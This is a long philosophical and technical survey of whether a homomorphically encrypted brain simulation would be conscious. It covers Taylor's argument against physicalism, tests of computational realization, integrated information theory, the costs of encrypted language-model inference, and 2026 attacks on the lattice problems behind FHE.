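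Taylor also considers a computer whose memory contains a valid encrypted mind by chance, so there was never a key to look up. This is possible but extremely unlikely. In the whole-number scheme with the security parameter at 128, the chance that three random numbers would fit a common key is below 1 in 10^9000, and an encrypted brain would need far more numbers. When another commenter dismissed thought experiments about such improbable states, Taylor agreed that this one was somewhat suspect and said she used it mainly to support the intuition about the past.

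### Three ways reality could produce the mind

Taylor asks whether g is efficiently computable if h isn't. An observer who knew everything about reality, not just physics, might be able to work out the encrypted person's thoughts. The underlying reality might also have more computing power than physics does. These possibilities give three outcomes.

| Outcome | Is g efficient with the computing power of reality? | Is g efficient with the computing power of physics? |
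|---|---|---|
| A: mind exceeds reality | No | No |
| B: reality computes more than physics | Yes | No |
| C: reality holds more information than physics | Yes | Yes |

Under A, someone with complete knowledge of reality still couldn't efficiently work out what everyone is experiencing. For example, they couldn't efficiently work out how the objects around an encrypted person look to that person. Taylor finds this unsatisfactory, though not clearly wrong. To her, it is as if producing the experience required an extra computation, such as a search for the key, that has nowhere in reality to happen.

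Under B, the extra computation takes place in whatever underlies our universe. Taylor illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Such a grid can run any computer program, and we could simulate a grid that contained living things. If those creatures encrypted their messages with RSA, a quantum computer in our world could decrypt them, but nothing that ran efficiently inside the grid could. Our own universe might be related to a more powerful one in the same way.

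Under C, reality contains additional facts that make the mind easy to find. For instance, it might store high-level patterns as well as the positions of particles. Taylor mentions HashLife, an algorithm that runs the Game of Life faster by storing large blocks of cells and reusing them, but she says the comparison is loose. The additional facts would be odd because, by step 4, physics already fixes every mental state, so they would only make the mind quicker to find.

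Taylor is fairly confident that digital computers can be conscious and pretty sure that moving or deleting the key makes no difference, so she thinks a mind without a key is probably conscious. She finds A the least intuitive outcome. B seems to her to have the fewest conceptual problems, though it raises the question of why we find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing. She calls C fun to imagine and, in the comments, reasonably likely. She says it would be dogmatic to be confident in either B or C, but her main working view is that one of the two is true, which would contradict strict physicalism.

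The case against physicalism depends entirely on rejecting A. If R and P are the same, as strict physicalists think, then g and h are the same map. So if h isn't efficient, g isn't either, which is outcome A. The ten premises are therefore compatible with strict physicalism, and only the additional assumption that reality determines minds efficiently rules it out.

### Why minds might not need an efficient explanation

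A commenter, J Bostock, thought A was the most intuitive outcome and saw no reason why something that knows the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Another commenter argued similarly that a brain has its own computing power and shouldn't need outside computation to make its experiences real.

Taylor defended the demand for efficiency with the speed prior, which gives more probability to worlds that take less computation. She had given a rough reason for this prior in *a computational complexity argument for many worlds*. In a big universe where many computations run, those that need less computation run more often and produce more observers. By the same reasoning, some process produces our experiences, and it is probably fairly efficient. She compared this to bitcoin mining, where anyone who sees the answer to a hard computational problem assumes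 that a computer somewhere did the work.

The comparison doesn't fit very well, because a bitcoin miner has to search for an answer that nobody knew before, while whoever encrypts a brain scan starts with the readable version and can easily turn it into ciphertexts. The computer then simulates the brain's activity in encrypted form, and the computation this takes grows only in proportion to the original computation. Nothing has to break the encryption unless experiences require someone or something to read the ciphertexts from outside, which a functionalist who has accepted step 9 has already denied.

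Bostock also wondered whether the encrypted mind is so hard to read. Encryption only moves the brain's states into a different space, so an observer who can build a causal model of an ordinary brain might do the same for the encrypted one. Another commenter replied that anyone can build a causal model by describing how the computer works, but that this wouldn't provide understanding. Someone who studies a readable brain can watch what it sees and does, and can notice when it returns to a similar state. Without the key, the encrypted brain, its surroundings and its actions all look like random bits, and similar states look unrelated.

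### Rainbows and encrypted robots

Taylor's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that nobody can efficiently compute something from physics to the claim that it exceeds physics. One commenter tested this step with the example of a rainbow. The state of the air, water and light fixes how the rainbow looks to someone who sees it, yet an outsider who knew the position of every particle might have no efficient way to compute exactly how it looks. Nobody concludes from this that the look of a rainbow goes beyond physics. The commenter argued that physics determines the appearance for both the rainbow and the encrypted mind, and that the only thing missing is an efficient way for an outsider to reconstruct it.

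Taylor doubted that the rainbow was like this, because it involves no encryption. She didn't think it obvious that ordinary large-scale features are hard to compute from particles. The future of a turbulent fluid is difficult to predict, but its present shape is easy to compute from the positions of its molecules. Interpreting a detailed scan of a small animal would take a lot of work, but no part of it clearly requires exponential time. If computing the rainbow's appearance did turn out to be as hard as breaking encryption, she would say that its appearance exceeds physics too.

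She is probably right about rainbows, but the objection doesn't depend on them. Suppose someone carves a long list of learning-with-errors equations into a stone. The carving almost certainly determines the secret numbers, though nobody knows an efficient way to find them. It would be strange to infer from this that reality must contain something besides the stone.

Taylor accepts that facts can be hard to compute without being remarkable. But she says beliefs and experiences are different because somebody has access to them. The secret in the stone is only a mathematical consequence of the carving, whereas an encrypted person sees the room they are in.

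Another commenter, Adele Lopez, proposed a case that helps to test this reply, in which a simulated robot replaces the conscious person. The robot has sensors and does some basic reasoning, so it "knows" various facts about its surroundings. If the computer encrypts the robot and its surroundings, the robot still has access to its sensor readings, and outsiders don't. But this access consists of additions and multiplications that the computer performs on ciphertexts, and a physical description of the computer includes all of them. The robot's knowledge therefore doesn't require a more powerful or better-informed reality. If a person's access to their own thoughts is different in kind, the reason must have to do with consciousness rather than encryption.

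Taylor granted part of this. She said that facts about any homomorphically encrypted computation are beyond physics in her sense, and that she focuses on mental facts because they are harder to dismiss as unreal. The rainbow's defender had objected that almost everything interesting, including weather and economies, might exceed physics by this standard. She answered that this shows reductionism, as a view about what exists, isn't strictly true. By then they disagreed largely about whether "exists in the physical state" should mean that the state determines something or that a limited observer could extract it from the state.

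### Looking from inside

A commenter, Livengood, suggested a way around the limit. Like Alice with the emails, the observer could run an encrypted copy of themselves on the hidden mind and let the copy read that mind's thoughts. If several hidden minds were encrypted under different keys, the observer could nest encrypted copies until the innermost one had seen them all. If this worked, an all-knowing observer would miss nothing, and the three outcomes might not arise.

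Taylor first asked whether the observer would need the secret key. Livengood replied that the public key is enough, and Taylor called it an interesting hypothetical. Livengood later had doubts, because the machine needs only the evaluation key to keep running, and in some schemes people may be unable to derive the public key from it.

In the whole-number scheme, at least, that isn't an obstacle. The plain number 1 works as a ciphertext for 1, because dividing it by the secret key, 101, leaves a remainder of 1, which is odd. It hides nothing, but the observer doesn't need to hide their own brain. If the copy contains a plain 1 and the hidden mind contains 712, which also encrypts 1, the machine can add them to get 713. Dividing 713 by 101 leaves 6, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the correct result for 1 XOR 1. The observer could therefore put in their own brain scan as ordinary 0s and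 1s.

The more serious problem is that the copy, like Alice, can't tell anyone outside what it has learned. Nesting also makes the computation time grow exponentially with the number of minds. If each layer of encryption makes the computation 1,000 times slower, ten layers make it 10^30 times slower. The observer could run a separate copy for each mind instead, but then no single copy would know everything.

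Even so, the proposal weakens the case against outcome A. The hidden thoughts are inaccessible to anyone who needs a readable answer outside the encryption, but a physical process can use them easily. One commenter suggested that physics may contain several points of view, none of which gives efficient access to everything. In that commenter's view, reading an encrypted brain is much harder than reading an ordinary one, but both involve turning raw physical data into a high-level description.

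### What physicalism requires

Whether Taylor's argument threatens physicalism depends on how physicalism is defined. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* uses the word for the view that all conscious entities are fundamentally composed of matter. An encrypted mind is compatible with that view because the computer is made of matter. A stricter definition says that the physical facts fix the mental facts in every possible world, without extra laws. Neither definition limits how long it may take to compute the mental facts from the physical ones, and the ciphertexts and public data fix the contents of an encrypted computation by mathematics alone.

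Strict physicalism in Taylor's sense therefore survives if its defenders accept outcome A, but they must give up the hope that complete physical knowledge would in practice reveal every mind and what it is thinking. Taylor has a fair point about how people describe the world. Physicists leave out of their basic theory anything they could in principle reconstruct from it, and they usually ignore how much computation that would take. For an observer with limited computing power, a description that includes the decryption key is much more useful than one that leaves it out. But the key would be just as useful to someone trying to read an encrypted weather forecast, and nobody would say that the forecast was missing from the computer until someone found the key.

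Encryption doesn't support dualism either. Chalmers accepts natural supervenience but rejects physicalism because he thinks a world physically identical to ours could have contained no experience. In such a world, the same ciphertexts would decrypt to the same simulated brain activity with the same key, and finding that key would be just as hard, so the difficulty of decryption couldn't explain why that world lacked experience.

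## Do the hidden states belong to the machine itself? Tests of realization in 2026

Most arguments about the encrypted brain assume that if decryption turns a machine's states into those of a brain simulation, the machine is running that simulation. Philosophers have proposed several tests of when a physical system has the computational states that people attribute to it. Chalmers wrote his before FHE existed, and Kanai and Ma don't discuss encryption in their 2026 paper, so applying their tests to an encrypted brain goes beyond what they wrote.

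### One region for each neuron

A simple encrypted simulation seems to meet Chalmers's conditions, because each bit of the simulated brain has its own physical region and the machine would have computed correctly from any other combination of bits.

Mallah states the basic rules for implementation so that some physical states can stand for nothing. The mapping here leaves out some of the machine's possible states, because a number too far from every multiple of the key doesn't reliably stand for anything. A laptop's mapping likewise leaves out voltages halfway between those that stand for 0 and 1.

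The answer is less clear for packed schemes, which put many values into one ciphertext. Suppose one bit per neuron were enough and each ciphertext held 4,096 bits. The 86 billion neurons of a human brain would then fit into about 21 million ciphertexts, and each neuron would share its region of memory with 4,095 others. On a strict reading, this machine fails Chalmers's condition. It would pass if we counted each whole ciphertext as one component with 2^4096 possible values, but it would then be implementing a different computation, whose description does not include which neuron affects which.

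The result also depends on what the operator packs together. The operator could pack 4,096 neurons of one brain into a ciphertext, or run 4,096 brains at once and pack the same neuron from each into a ciphertext. In the second arrangement, no two neurons of the same brain would share a region, so every brain would pass. It is hard to believe that the second arrangement produces 4,096 minds and the first produces none.

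A functionalist can reply that requiring separate regions was only a way to ensure that the components are independent. Mallah takes this view and replaces the requirement with two rules about information. The physical quantity that stands for a component must not reveal the values of other components at the same moment. It also must not reveal more about the earlier values that produced it than the component's own value does.

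Packing breaks the rule about other components, since one number contains all 4,096 bits. Mallah introduced that rule to stop people from treating a single number as many bits under a mapping that itself does the computing. Decryption doesn't do the computing, so the reason for the rule doesn't apply here. He also suggests relaxing his rules where a machine's own transitions mark out the components, and the arithmetic in a packed scheme acts on each hidden value separately.

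The rule about earlier values is a problem even without packing. With the secret key 101, 305 and 408 are ciphertexts for 0. Their product, 124,440, is 8 more than a multiple of 101, so it also encrypts 0. From that bit alone, we can't tell whether one input or both were 0. But if new ciphertexts are never more than 5 above a multiple of 101, the remainder of 8 can only have come from 2 × 4, and since both numbers are even, both inputs were 0. The ciphertext therefore contains part of its own history, which an ordinary memory cell holding the result 0 does not. In this respect it is like the pointer on Mallah's scale, which shows exactly which weights are there.

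Mallah has a looser version of the test for cases where the extra detail is harmless. It groups neighboring physical values into ranges and depends only on what the range reveals. This works for voltages and pointers but not for ciphertexts. Since 712 encrypts a 1, 713 encrypts a 0 and 714 encrypts a 1 again, nearly every range would contain just one number.

An encrypted simulation can therefore fail this test even when a readable one passes. That still seems a poor reason to deny that the encrypted machine runs the simulation. Cryptographers can hide the history by adding a much noisier ciphertext for 0 to each result, and they sometimes do this to stop the owner of the key from learning about the program. It would be strange if that precaution determined whether there was a conscious mind in the machine.

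### Where the states come from

Kanai and Ma think a mapping can preserve every transition and still not describe anything that belongs to the system. They therefore distinguish implementation from intrinsic realization, which also requires the states in the mapping to be the system's own. Each group of physical states that counts as one computational state must correspond to a real distinction in the system, one that affects how the system behaves and responds to disturbances. They argue that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it depends on intrinsic realization.

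They set five conditions for a grouping of physical states to be intrinsic:

- Physical processes inside the system carry it from one group to another.
- Interventions change the transitions between groups in a lawful way.
- Renaming the system's variables leaves the structure the same.
- The groups differ in their causal roles, not just in what someone takes them to mean.
- The current group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group.

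The main example is a machine with two one-bit registers, x and y, and an input u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the value of x XOR u, using the old value of x. This machine is easy to encrypt. Suppose x contains 712, y contains 508 and u is 305, which encrypt 1, 1 and 0 respectively. The encrypted machine copies 508 into x and puts 712 + 305 = 1,017 into y. Both numbers encrypt 1, the value the original machine would have in each register.

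For Kanai and Ma, it matters whether the ciphertexts that hide a 1 are a real group of the machine's states or just a list that someone with the key could write down. The numbers 712 and 714 hide a 1, and 713 doesn't.

### Changing a bit without reading it

The best evidence that the group is real comes from interventions. The crude neuron switches on when at least two of its three inputs are on. Its inputs are again 712, 508 and 305, and the table shows what happens when someone changes the second one.

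| Change to the second input | Second input | Neuron's number | Remainder modulo 101 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 508 | 733,796 | 31 | On |
| Add 1 | 509 | 734,813 | 38 | Off |
| Add 2 | 510 | 735,830 | 45 | On |

Adding 1 to the number flips the hidden bit, and the neuron switches off. Adding 2 changes the number more, but the hidden bit stays the same and the neuron stays on. So whether the neuron is on depends on the hidden bit, not on the size of the number. People without the key can make these changes, but they can't see the effect on the neuron.

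According to *Representation biases*, many neuroscientists count a pattern of brain activity as a representation if they can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing it changes behavior in the expected way. Researchers normally have to decode a pattern before they know what to change. But anyone who knows where an encrypted neuron's ciphertext is can change it, even though only someone with the key can decode it. If decoding matters only because it tells researchers what is there, the difficulty of decoding the hidden bit is no reason to think it isn't part of the machine.

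The hidden bits also largely meet the other conditions. As long as the noise stays small, the next hidden bits depend only on the current ones and the input. Nobody chose the grouping to fit a particular run, since the machine's public data normally determine the key.

Encryption helps answer Maudlin's objection that idle parts of a machine can't affect experience. Kanai and Ma respond to him by counting only components that help produce what actually happens. An encrypted program computes every branch on every run, so it leaves much less machinery idle than an ordinary program does.

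But this advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose the hidden bit in 712 selects between 508 and 305. The machine computes 712 × 508 + 713 × 305 = 579,161, which leaves 27 modulo 101 and so hides a 1. Without the canceled branch, 713 × 305, it would have computed 712 × 508 = 361,696, which leaves 15 and also hides a 1. The canceled branch changed the number but not the hidden bit. Whether that branch helped produce what happened depends on whether the machine's states are its numbers or its hidden bits, which is the point in dispute.

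### What the hardware responds to

The case against counting the hidden bits as the machine's own states starts with ordinary hardware. A laptop transistor switches when a voltage passes a threshold, and slightly different high voltages have the same effect, so the hardware itself groups them into one state. No part of the encrypted machine groups 712 and 714 this way. Adding 508 to each gives 1,220 and 1,222, which are still different, and no circuit does one thing when the hidden bit is 1 and another when it is 0. Even in the table, the effect of flipping a hidden bit appears only in another hidden bit.

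Kanai and Ma warn that states that belong only to an observer's code may stop behaving like states of the computation when something disturbs the system. Suppose a stray particle changes one binary digit in memory. In a readable simulation that stores one bit per neuron, this might simply switch a neuron on or off. In the whole-number scheme with the security parameter at 128, a ciphertext has about 34 billion digits, and only about one in two million of them has a place value less than half the key. Changing almost any other digit leaves the number at an essentially random distance from the nearest multiple of the key. When the machine multiplies that number by other ciphertexts, the results no longer fit any single value for the neuron, as if it were on for some of its neighbors and off for others.

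This is partly a difference of degree. If the machine refreshed the damaged ciphertext before using it, the damage would usually leave at most one wrong bit. A defender can also point out that Kanai and Ma count only "admissible" interventions, which have to belong to the system's own physical organization. Unlike a particle strike, adding one ciphertext to another is something this machine is built to do.

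The word "admissible" also applies to what we may read out of the system, which is a problem for the defender. In an earlier version of Kanai and Ma's account, two states are the same if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. States 712 and 714 are then different if the encrypted machine outputs ciphertexts, but the same if a device decrypts its outputs. Attaching the device would change which states the machine has, so the presence of the key would matter again. The 2026 account adds readings of the internal parts, but it doesn't specify whether a decrypted bit is an admissible reading of a machine that has no readable key.

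The five conditions therefore don't decide the case. The hidden bits meet them if decrypted readings are admissible, but probably fail if a group is real only when some part of the hardware responds to it. Kanai and Ma acknowledge a related gap. A system can have intrinsic groupings at several levels of detail, and they don't say which level matters for consciousness.

### Integrated information theory

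On some theories, this question doesn't arise because an ordinary computer can't have a human mind, even when it runs a readable simulation. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, starts from features that every experience supposedly has, such as being unified, and derives from them what a conscious physical system must be like. According to IIT, such a system must have causal power over itself that doesn't reduce to the powers of its separate parts. A quantity called Φ measures this.

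Tononi and Koch (2014) concluded in *Consciousness* that a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. The later published version compares this to simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through the argument for small systems made of on-off units. In each pair they studied, a basic stored-program computer perfectly simulated the other system. They showed that, under IIT, two such systems can do the same thing without having the same experience, and that this doesn't depend on what the simulated system does.

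*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives a simple example of why function isn't enough. Three small circuits each count eight coins and then open a gate. They have the same inputs and outputs and even go through the same sequence of overall states. But their units affect one another in different ways, so the theory assigns them different causal structures.

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that, whatever software it was running, a computer would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure instead of forming a single causal entity. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) likewise notes that IIT gives the same result for a digital computer whatever program it runs, even a flawless brain simulation. The result should therefore be the same for an encrypted simulation. IIT also avoids the problem of minds that nobody can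 find, because its measure depends on the hardware's wiring and state, neither of which is encrypted.

According to IIT, however, a silicon brain could be conscious if its parts affected one another much as neurons do. Someone might build an encrypted brain like that, with a separate device for each neuron and ciphertexts passing between the devices. Whether it would be conscious under IIT would then depend on which physical things count as the basic units.

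Kanai and Ma object that taking hardware elements as the units is itself a choice made from outside. They suggest that a unit could be a combination of elements, such as a linear mixture of hardware variables. Encryption schemes based on learning with errors use much the same kind of mixture to decrypt. For example, if the secret numbers are 3 and 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 17, decrypting the ciphertext (2, 5, 8) means computing 8 − 3 × 2 − 7 × 5. The result is 1 modulo 17, which is close to 0, so the hidden bit is 0. If mixtures like this can be units, the hidden bits are at least candidates for units.

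Another disagreement concerns how many levels of a system can be conscious. IIT allows only one, the level at which integrated information is greatest. Kanai and Ma don't assume this, so on their view the hidden brain could have experiences at its own level even if the hardware also had experiences at a finer level.

### Biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He gives examples of how closely a neuron's signals depend on its chemistry. Some neurons use nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some of a neuron's spikes seem to protect it from a buildup of damaging molecules. He suggests that it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is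 made of.

Computers are designed to allow that separation. Seth describes a higher level of a system as causally closed if nothing at the lower levels would help determine what happens next at the higher one. Software is closed in this way, but brain activity may not be. An encrypted simulation is an extreme case of closure. Each hidden bit can be encrypted as any of an enormous number of ciphertexts, and as long as the noise stays small, the choice of ciphertext doesn't affect the next hidden bits. Someone who thinks closure makes a level real could use this to argue that the hidden brain is real. For Seth, the closure would only show how unlike a living brain the machine is.

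Seth's view implies that neither the encrypted computer nor one running the readable version is conscious, because neither is alive. Kanai and Ma reply that anyone who thinks biology is essential has to say what it contributes, because a different material might do the same job. Seth presents his arguments as reasons to doubt computational functionalism, not as a disproof.

IIT and biological naturalism both reject the fifth step of *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, that a digital computer can be conscious, so the later steps about encryption pose no problem for them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories by the level of description that each treats as critical for consciousness. The five levels are behavior, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment.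 Encryption hides the machine's behavior from people without the key, and it can hide what the machine computes if the program is encrypted too. But anyone can still inspect the wiring and see that the machine has no metabolism. Drucker's puzzle is therefore mainly a problem for theories that treat computation as the critical level.

### A limit on complicated mappings

A functionalist who wants to say that the unencrypted mind is conscious but the encrypted one is not could limit how complicated the mapping from physical to functional states may be. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, argued that computers might have the right organization for consciousness but implement it in the wrong way. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, examine a later version of his proposal that limits "material complexity", which is high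 when a system's functional states are only indirectly related to its physical parts. For example, a company's financial health depends on ownership and debts, which depend on complicated legal rules and have no simple relation to the company's buildings and paper.

Shiller supports the limit with a thought experiment that resembles the encrypted brain. In it, a brain has trillions of neurons that fire in apparently random patterns. A spreadsheet gives rules for reinterpreting each neuron's state, and under those rules the activity exactly matches that of a human brain. The spreadsheet has no effect on the neurons. Shiller thinks it isn't intuitive that such a brain would be conscious.

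The decryption key plays the role of the spreadsheet, but the intuition about the spreadsheet may not carry over to it. The spreadsheet's rules for trillions of neurons could contain a great deal of information, and applying them might amount to simulating the human brain. The key is a single number that applies to every neuron, and using it doesn't involve running the simulation.

Dung and Kersten object that if Shiller's limits apply to computation in general, they imply that laptops don't compute, which no prominent theory of computation accepts. A limit that excluded only encrypted machines would have a similar problem. Suppose a hospital sends encrypted records to a server, which processes them and returns an encrypted diagnosis, and the hospital decrypts it to get the right answer. Something must have computed that answer, and only the server did enough work. So the limit has to be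 a special condition on consciousness rather than on computing, and it needs a separate justification.

Shiller's limits also don't separate the readable simulation from the encrypted one. He argues that conventional computers don't satisfy them, and Dung and Kersten find this part of his case convincing. A limit that excluded only the encrypted brain would have to fall somewhere between the two simulations, and it is hard to see where. The mapping has the same form with a 16,384-bit key as with the key 101. It takes longer to write down, but the main difference is that it is harder to discover without the key.

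If that difficulty is what matters, a mind's existence depends on how hard it is for other people to read. A defender could answer that the real problem is the hardware, no part of which responds to the hidden states, and that unreadability is only a symptom. This is a better reason because it concerns the machine rather than its readers. But it applies equally to encryption that anyone could break. In the insecure scheme with the key 3, no circuit responds to a number's remainder modulo 3 either. On this version of the view, a brain simulation encrypted with that key would have no mind, even though anyone could work out the key from a few of its numbers and follow every thought.

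## Encrypted AI models and the security of the encryption by the end of 2026

Nobody has run a brain simulation under FHE, but several research groups have run language models that way, usually to hide users' questions from the company that runs the model. These experiments give a rough idea of how much computation Drucker's scenario would require. The scenario also assumes that nobody can break the encryption, and several new attacks on the mathematical problems behind it appeared in 2026.

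### Running Llama on encrypted text

The largest language model in recent FHE papers appears to be Llama-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights (adjustable numbers). *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes Themis, a system that ran an encrypted input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) through all 32 layers of the model in about six minutes. It used one NVIDIA H100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU). An earlier system, THOR, took 1,652 seconds for the same job on the same hardware, 4.51 times as long.

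Without encryption, an H100 reads about 16 gigabytes of weights from memory and does about two trillion operations, which should take roughly ten milliseconds. By that estimate, encryption makes the model about 40,000 times slower.

*MOAI* (2026) lists the average GPU time of each step when Llama-3-8B processes a single input token. The steps add up to about 24 seconds per layer, or 13 minutes for the whole model. Multiplying by the largest weight matrices takes three quarters of that time, and bootstrapping takes about a seventh. At 13 minutes per token, a 500-token reply would take four and a half days, and Llama-3-8B is small by 2026 standards. *TurboFHE* (2026) divides such work among several GPUs, but still describes it as demanding in computation and memory.

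Only the user's data is encrypted in these runs. The slow steps in *MOAI* multiply encrypted values by readable weights, so whoever runs the server can read the entire model and tell which ciphertexts represent which of its units. This matches the version of the puzzle in which the program is readable. Encrypting the weights too would slow the multiplications.

These systems use a scheme called CKKS, which computes on approximate decimal numbers instead of exact bits and treats the noise as rounding error. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), one ciphertext takes up about 29 megabytes but holds up to 32,768 numbers, or less than a kilobyte per number. The early whole-number scheme needed about four gigabytes for a single bit. However, the decrypted states only approximately match those of the original program, and the simple mapping account requires an exact match. Functionalists can probably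 allow for this, since any simulation of a brain would also be approximate.

### Runs that need the user's help

The machine in Drucker's puzzle has to work alone because the key is in another galaxy, but many private AI systems don't. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), the server does only the linear steps, such as multiplying by weights, on ciphertexts. The data's owner does the nonlinear steps, decrypting the server's results partway through the model and sending back newly encrypted values. Someone who thinks that experience requires readable states could say that this hybrid has them, on the owner's computer. These decryptions affect what the server does next, unlike decryptions that only record a run. A hybrid therefore doesn't help decide whether an encrypted mind would be conscious when nobody has the key.

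THOR does a full pass through its model without help, but a reply takes many passes because a language model produces one token at a time and adds it to the next input. *MOAI* picks the highest of 128,256 encrypted scores in 2.5 seconds. However, *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports that no published system picks a token under encryption and then feeds it back into the encrypted state. The paper therefore had to construct a loop in which the user takes part to compare with its own method.

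A brain simulation would need such a loop too, since each state of the brain leads to the next. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (2026) describes a small experiment that is a closer match in this respect. It trained a neural network on encrypted examples without the owner's help. Ten passes through 4,800 examples took 49 minutes, and the network then got 90 percent of its test cases right. Each update depended on encrypted examples, so the updated weights were also ciphertexts, and the machine couldn't read them as they changed.

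### How long an encrypted brain would take

Nobody knows how many operations a brain simulation requires. Suppose it needs 10¹⁵ for each second of the person's life, or ten for each of about 100 trillion connections between neurons. One H100 can do roughly that many simple operations per second, although storing all the connections would take more than a thousand H100s. If encryption slows the simulation by a factor of 40,000, hardware that could run the unencrypted version in real time would need about 11 hours to simulate one second under encryption, and 40,000 years to simulate the year from the 2017 discussion.

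That assumes a brain simulation, like Llama, would do thousands of multiplications for every value it refreshes. A more pessimistic estimate assumes that each of the 10¹⁵ operations needs its own refresh, or bootstrapping. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reports bootstrapping 16,384 values in 6.1 milliseconds on one GPU. At that speed, one GPU would take about 12 years to simulate a second, and 100,000 GPUs would take about an hour if the work were spread perfectly. A short encrypted run would then be enormously expensive but physically possible, and the lack of a sufficiently detailed brain scan is probably a bigger obstacle.

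### A quantum attack on structured lattices

Most practical FHE schemes rely on a compact version of learning with errors. The original problem uses a completely random table of coefficients, but in the compact version each row after the first is the previous row shifted by one place, and the number that moves from the end to the front changes sign. For example, if the first row is (2, 5, 1, 3), the next rows are (−3, 2, 5, 1), (−1, −3, 2, 5) and (−5, −1, −3, 2).

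The first row therefore determines the rest, so *Cachemir*, which uses 65,536 columns, doesn't need to store a table of more than four billion numbers. Cryptographers call this problem Ring-LWE, and they call a related problem that combines several such blocks Module-LWE. The lattices behind both are "structured". Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore this structure and treat the lattices as if they were generic.

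On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, that exploits the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, some of whose members had received the results two weeks earlier, assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For k blocks of n columns each, the number of steps is about

n^(poly(k) · log n),

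where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k is fixed, this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. For instance, n^(log₂ n) is 2²⁵⁶ when n is 65,536 and 2²⁸⁹ when n is twice that. Doubling n squares the cost of an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, but here it multiplies the cost by only 2³³.

In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though he thought the constants made the attack impractical. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson added that the attack's complexity is exponential in a polynomial of the number of blocks, so a lot depends on whether anyone can improve that part.

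The attack is currently infeasible at realistic sizes. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest of the current US standards based on structured lattices. By Lloyd's estimate, the observable universe can have performed only about 2⁴⁰⁰. But CIRG expects improvements, and its estimate doesn't cover FHE. The two standards it considered use blocks of 256 columns and get more security by adding blocks. FHE schemes use much larger blocks, and the attack improves most on older methods when blocks are large. Making the blocks larger may therefore add less protection against quantum computers than designers expected, though this doesn't mean anyone can break FHE.

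The attack doesn't apply to unstructured lattices, which use random tables. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Goldwasser (2026) also writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that systems based on unstructured lattices are no weaker. She is a leading cryptographer, but she co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.

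FHE can use a random table instead of a structured one, as in the 2013 scheme by Gentry, Sahai and Waters, but this makes the keys larger and computation slower. Taylor's argument needs only one secure scheme, so an attack limited to Ring-LWE doesn't refute her premise that FHE can be secure. Even against Ring-LWE, the attack isn't efficient in the technical sense, because a quasi-polynomial number of steps eventually exceeds every polynomial. But the difference is small, so the random version is a much better basis for her premise.

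### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found by its AI. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of making each of n variables true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlines the refutation.

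The new algorithm is subexponential, which means that the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n, but it still isn't efficient. If the exponent were n/√(log₂ n), for example, a puzzle with a million variables would take about 2²²⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. An algorithm that takes n³ steps would need only about 2⁶⁰. P versus NP, which asks whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, is still open.

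An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would break every FHE scheme with a public key. Checking whether a proposed key fits the public data is easy, and any search whose answers are easy to check can be translated into a 3-SAT problem. A subexponential algorithm is much less of a threat, because the translation usually makes the problem larger. If an n-bit key became a problem with n² variables, solving it could take longer than trying every key.

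*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives a more compact translation that avoids this problem for a form of Ring-LWE whose secret consists of 0s and 1s. ChatGPT wrote the document with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack based on this translation runs on an ordinary computer and is slightly subexponential. But the underlying algorithm becomes useful only at astronomical sizes, so the document gives no size at which the attack would beat existing ones.

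Random tables also have a subexponential attack for certain ranges of the numbers and errors. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proved that an ordinary computer can solve those cases in about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, apart from a constant in the exponent. The improvement over an exponential attack is small because ln ln n grows very slowly, from 2.4 when n is 65,536 to only 3 when n is a billion.

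| Problem | Classical attacks found in 2026 | Quantum attacks found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
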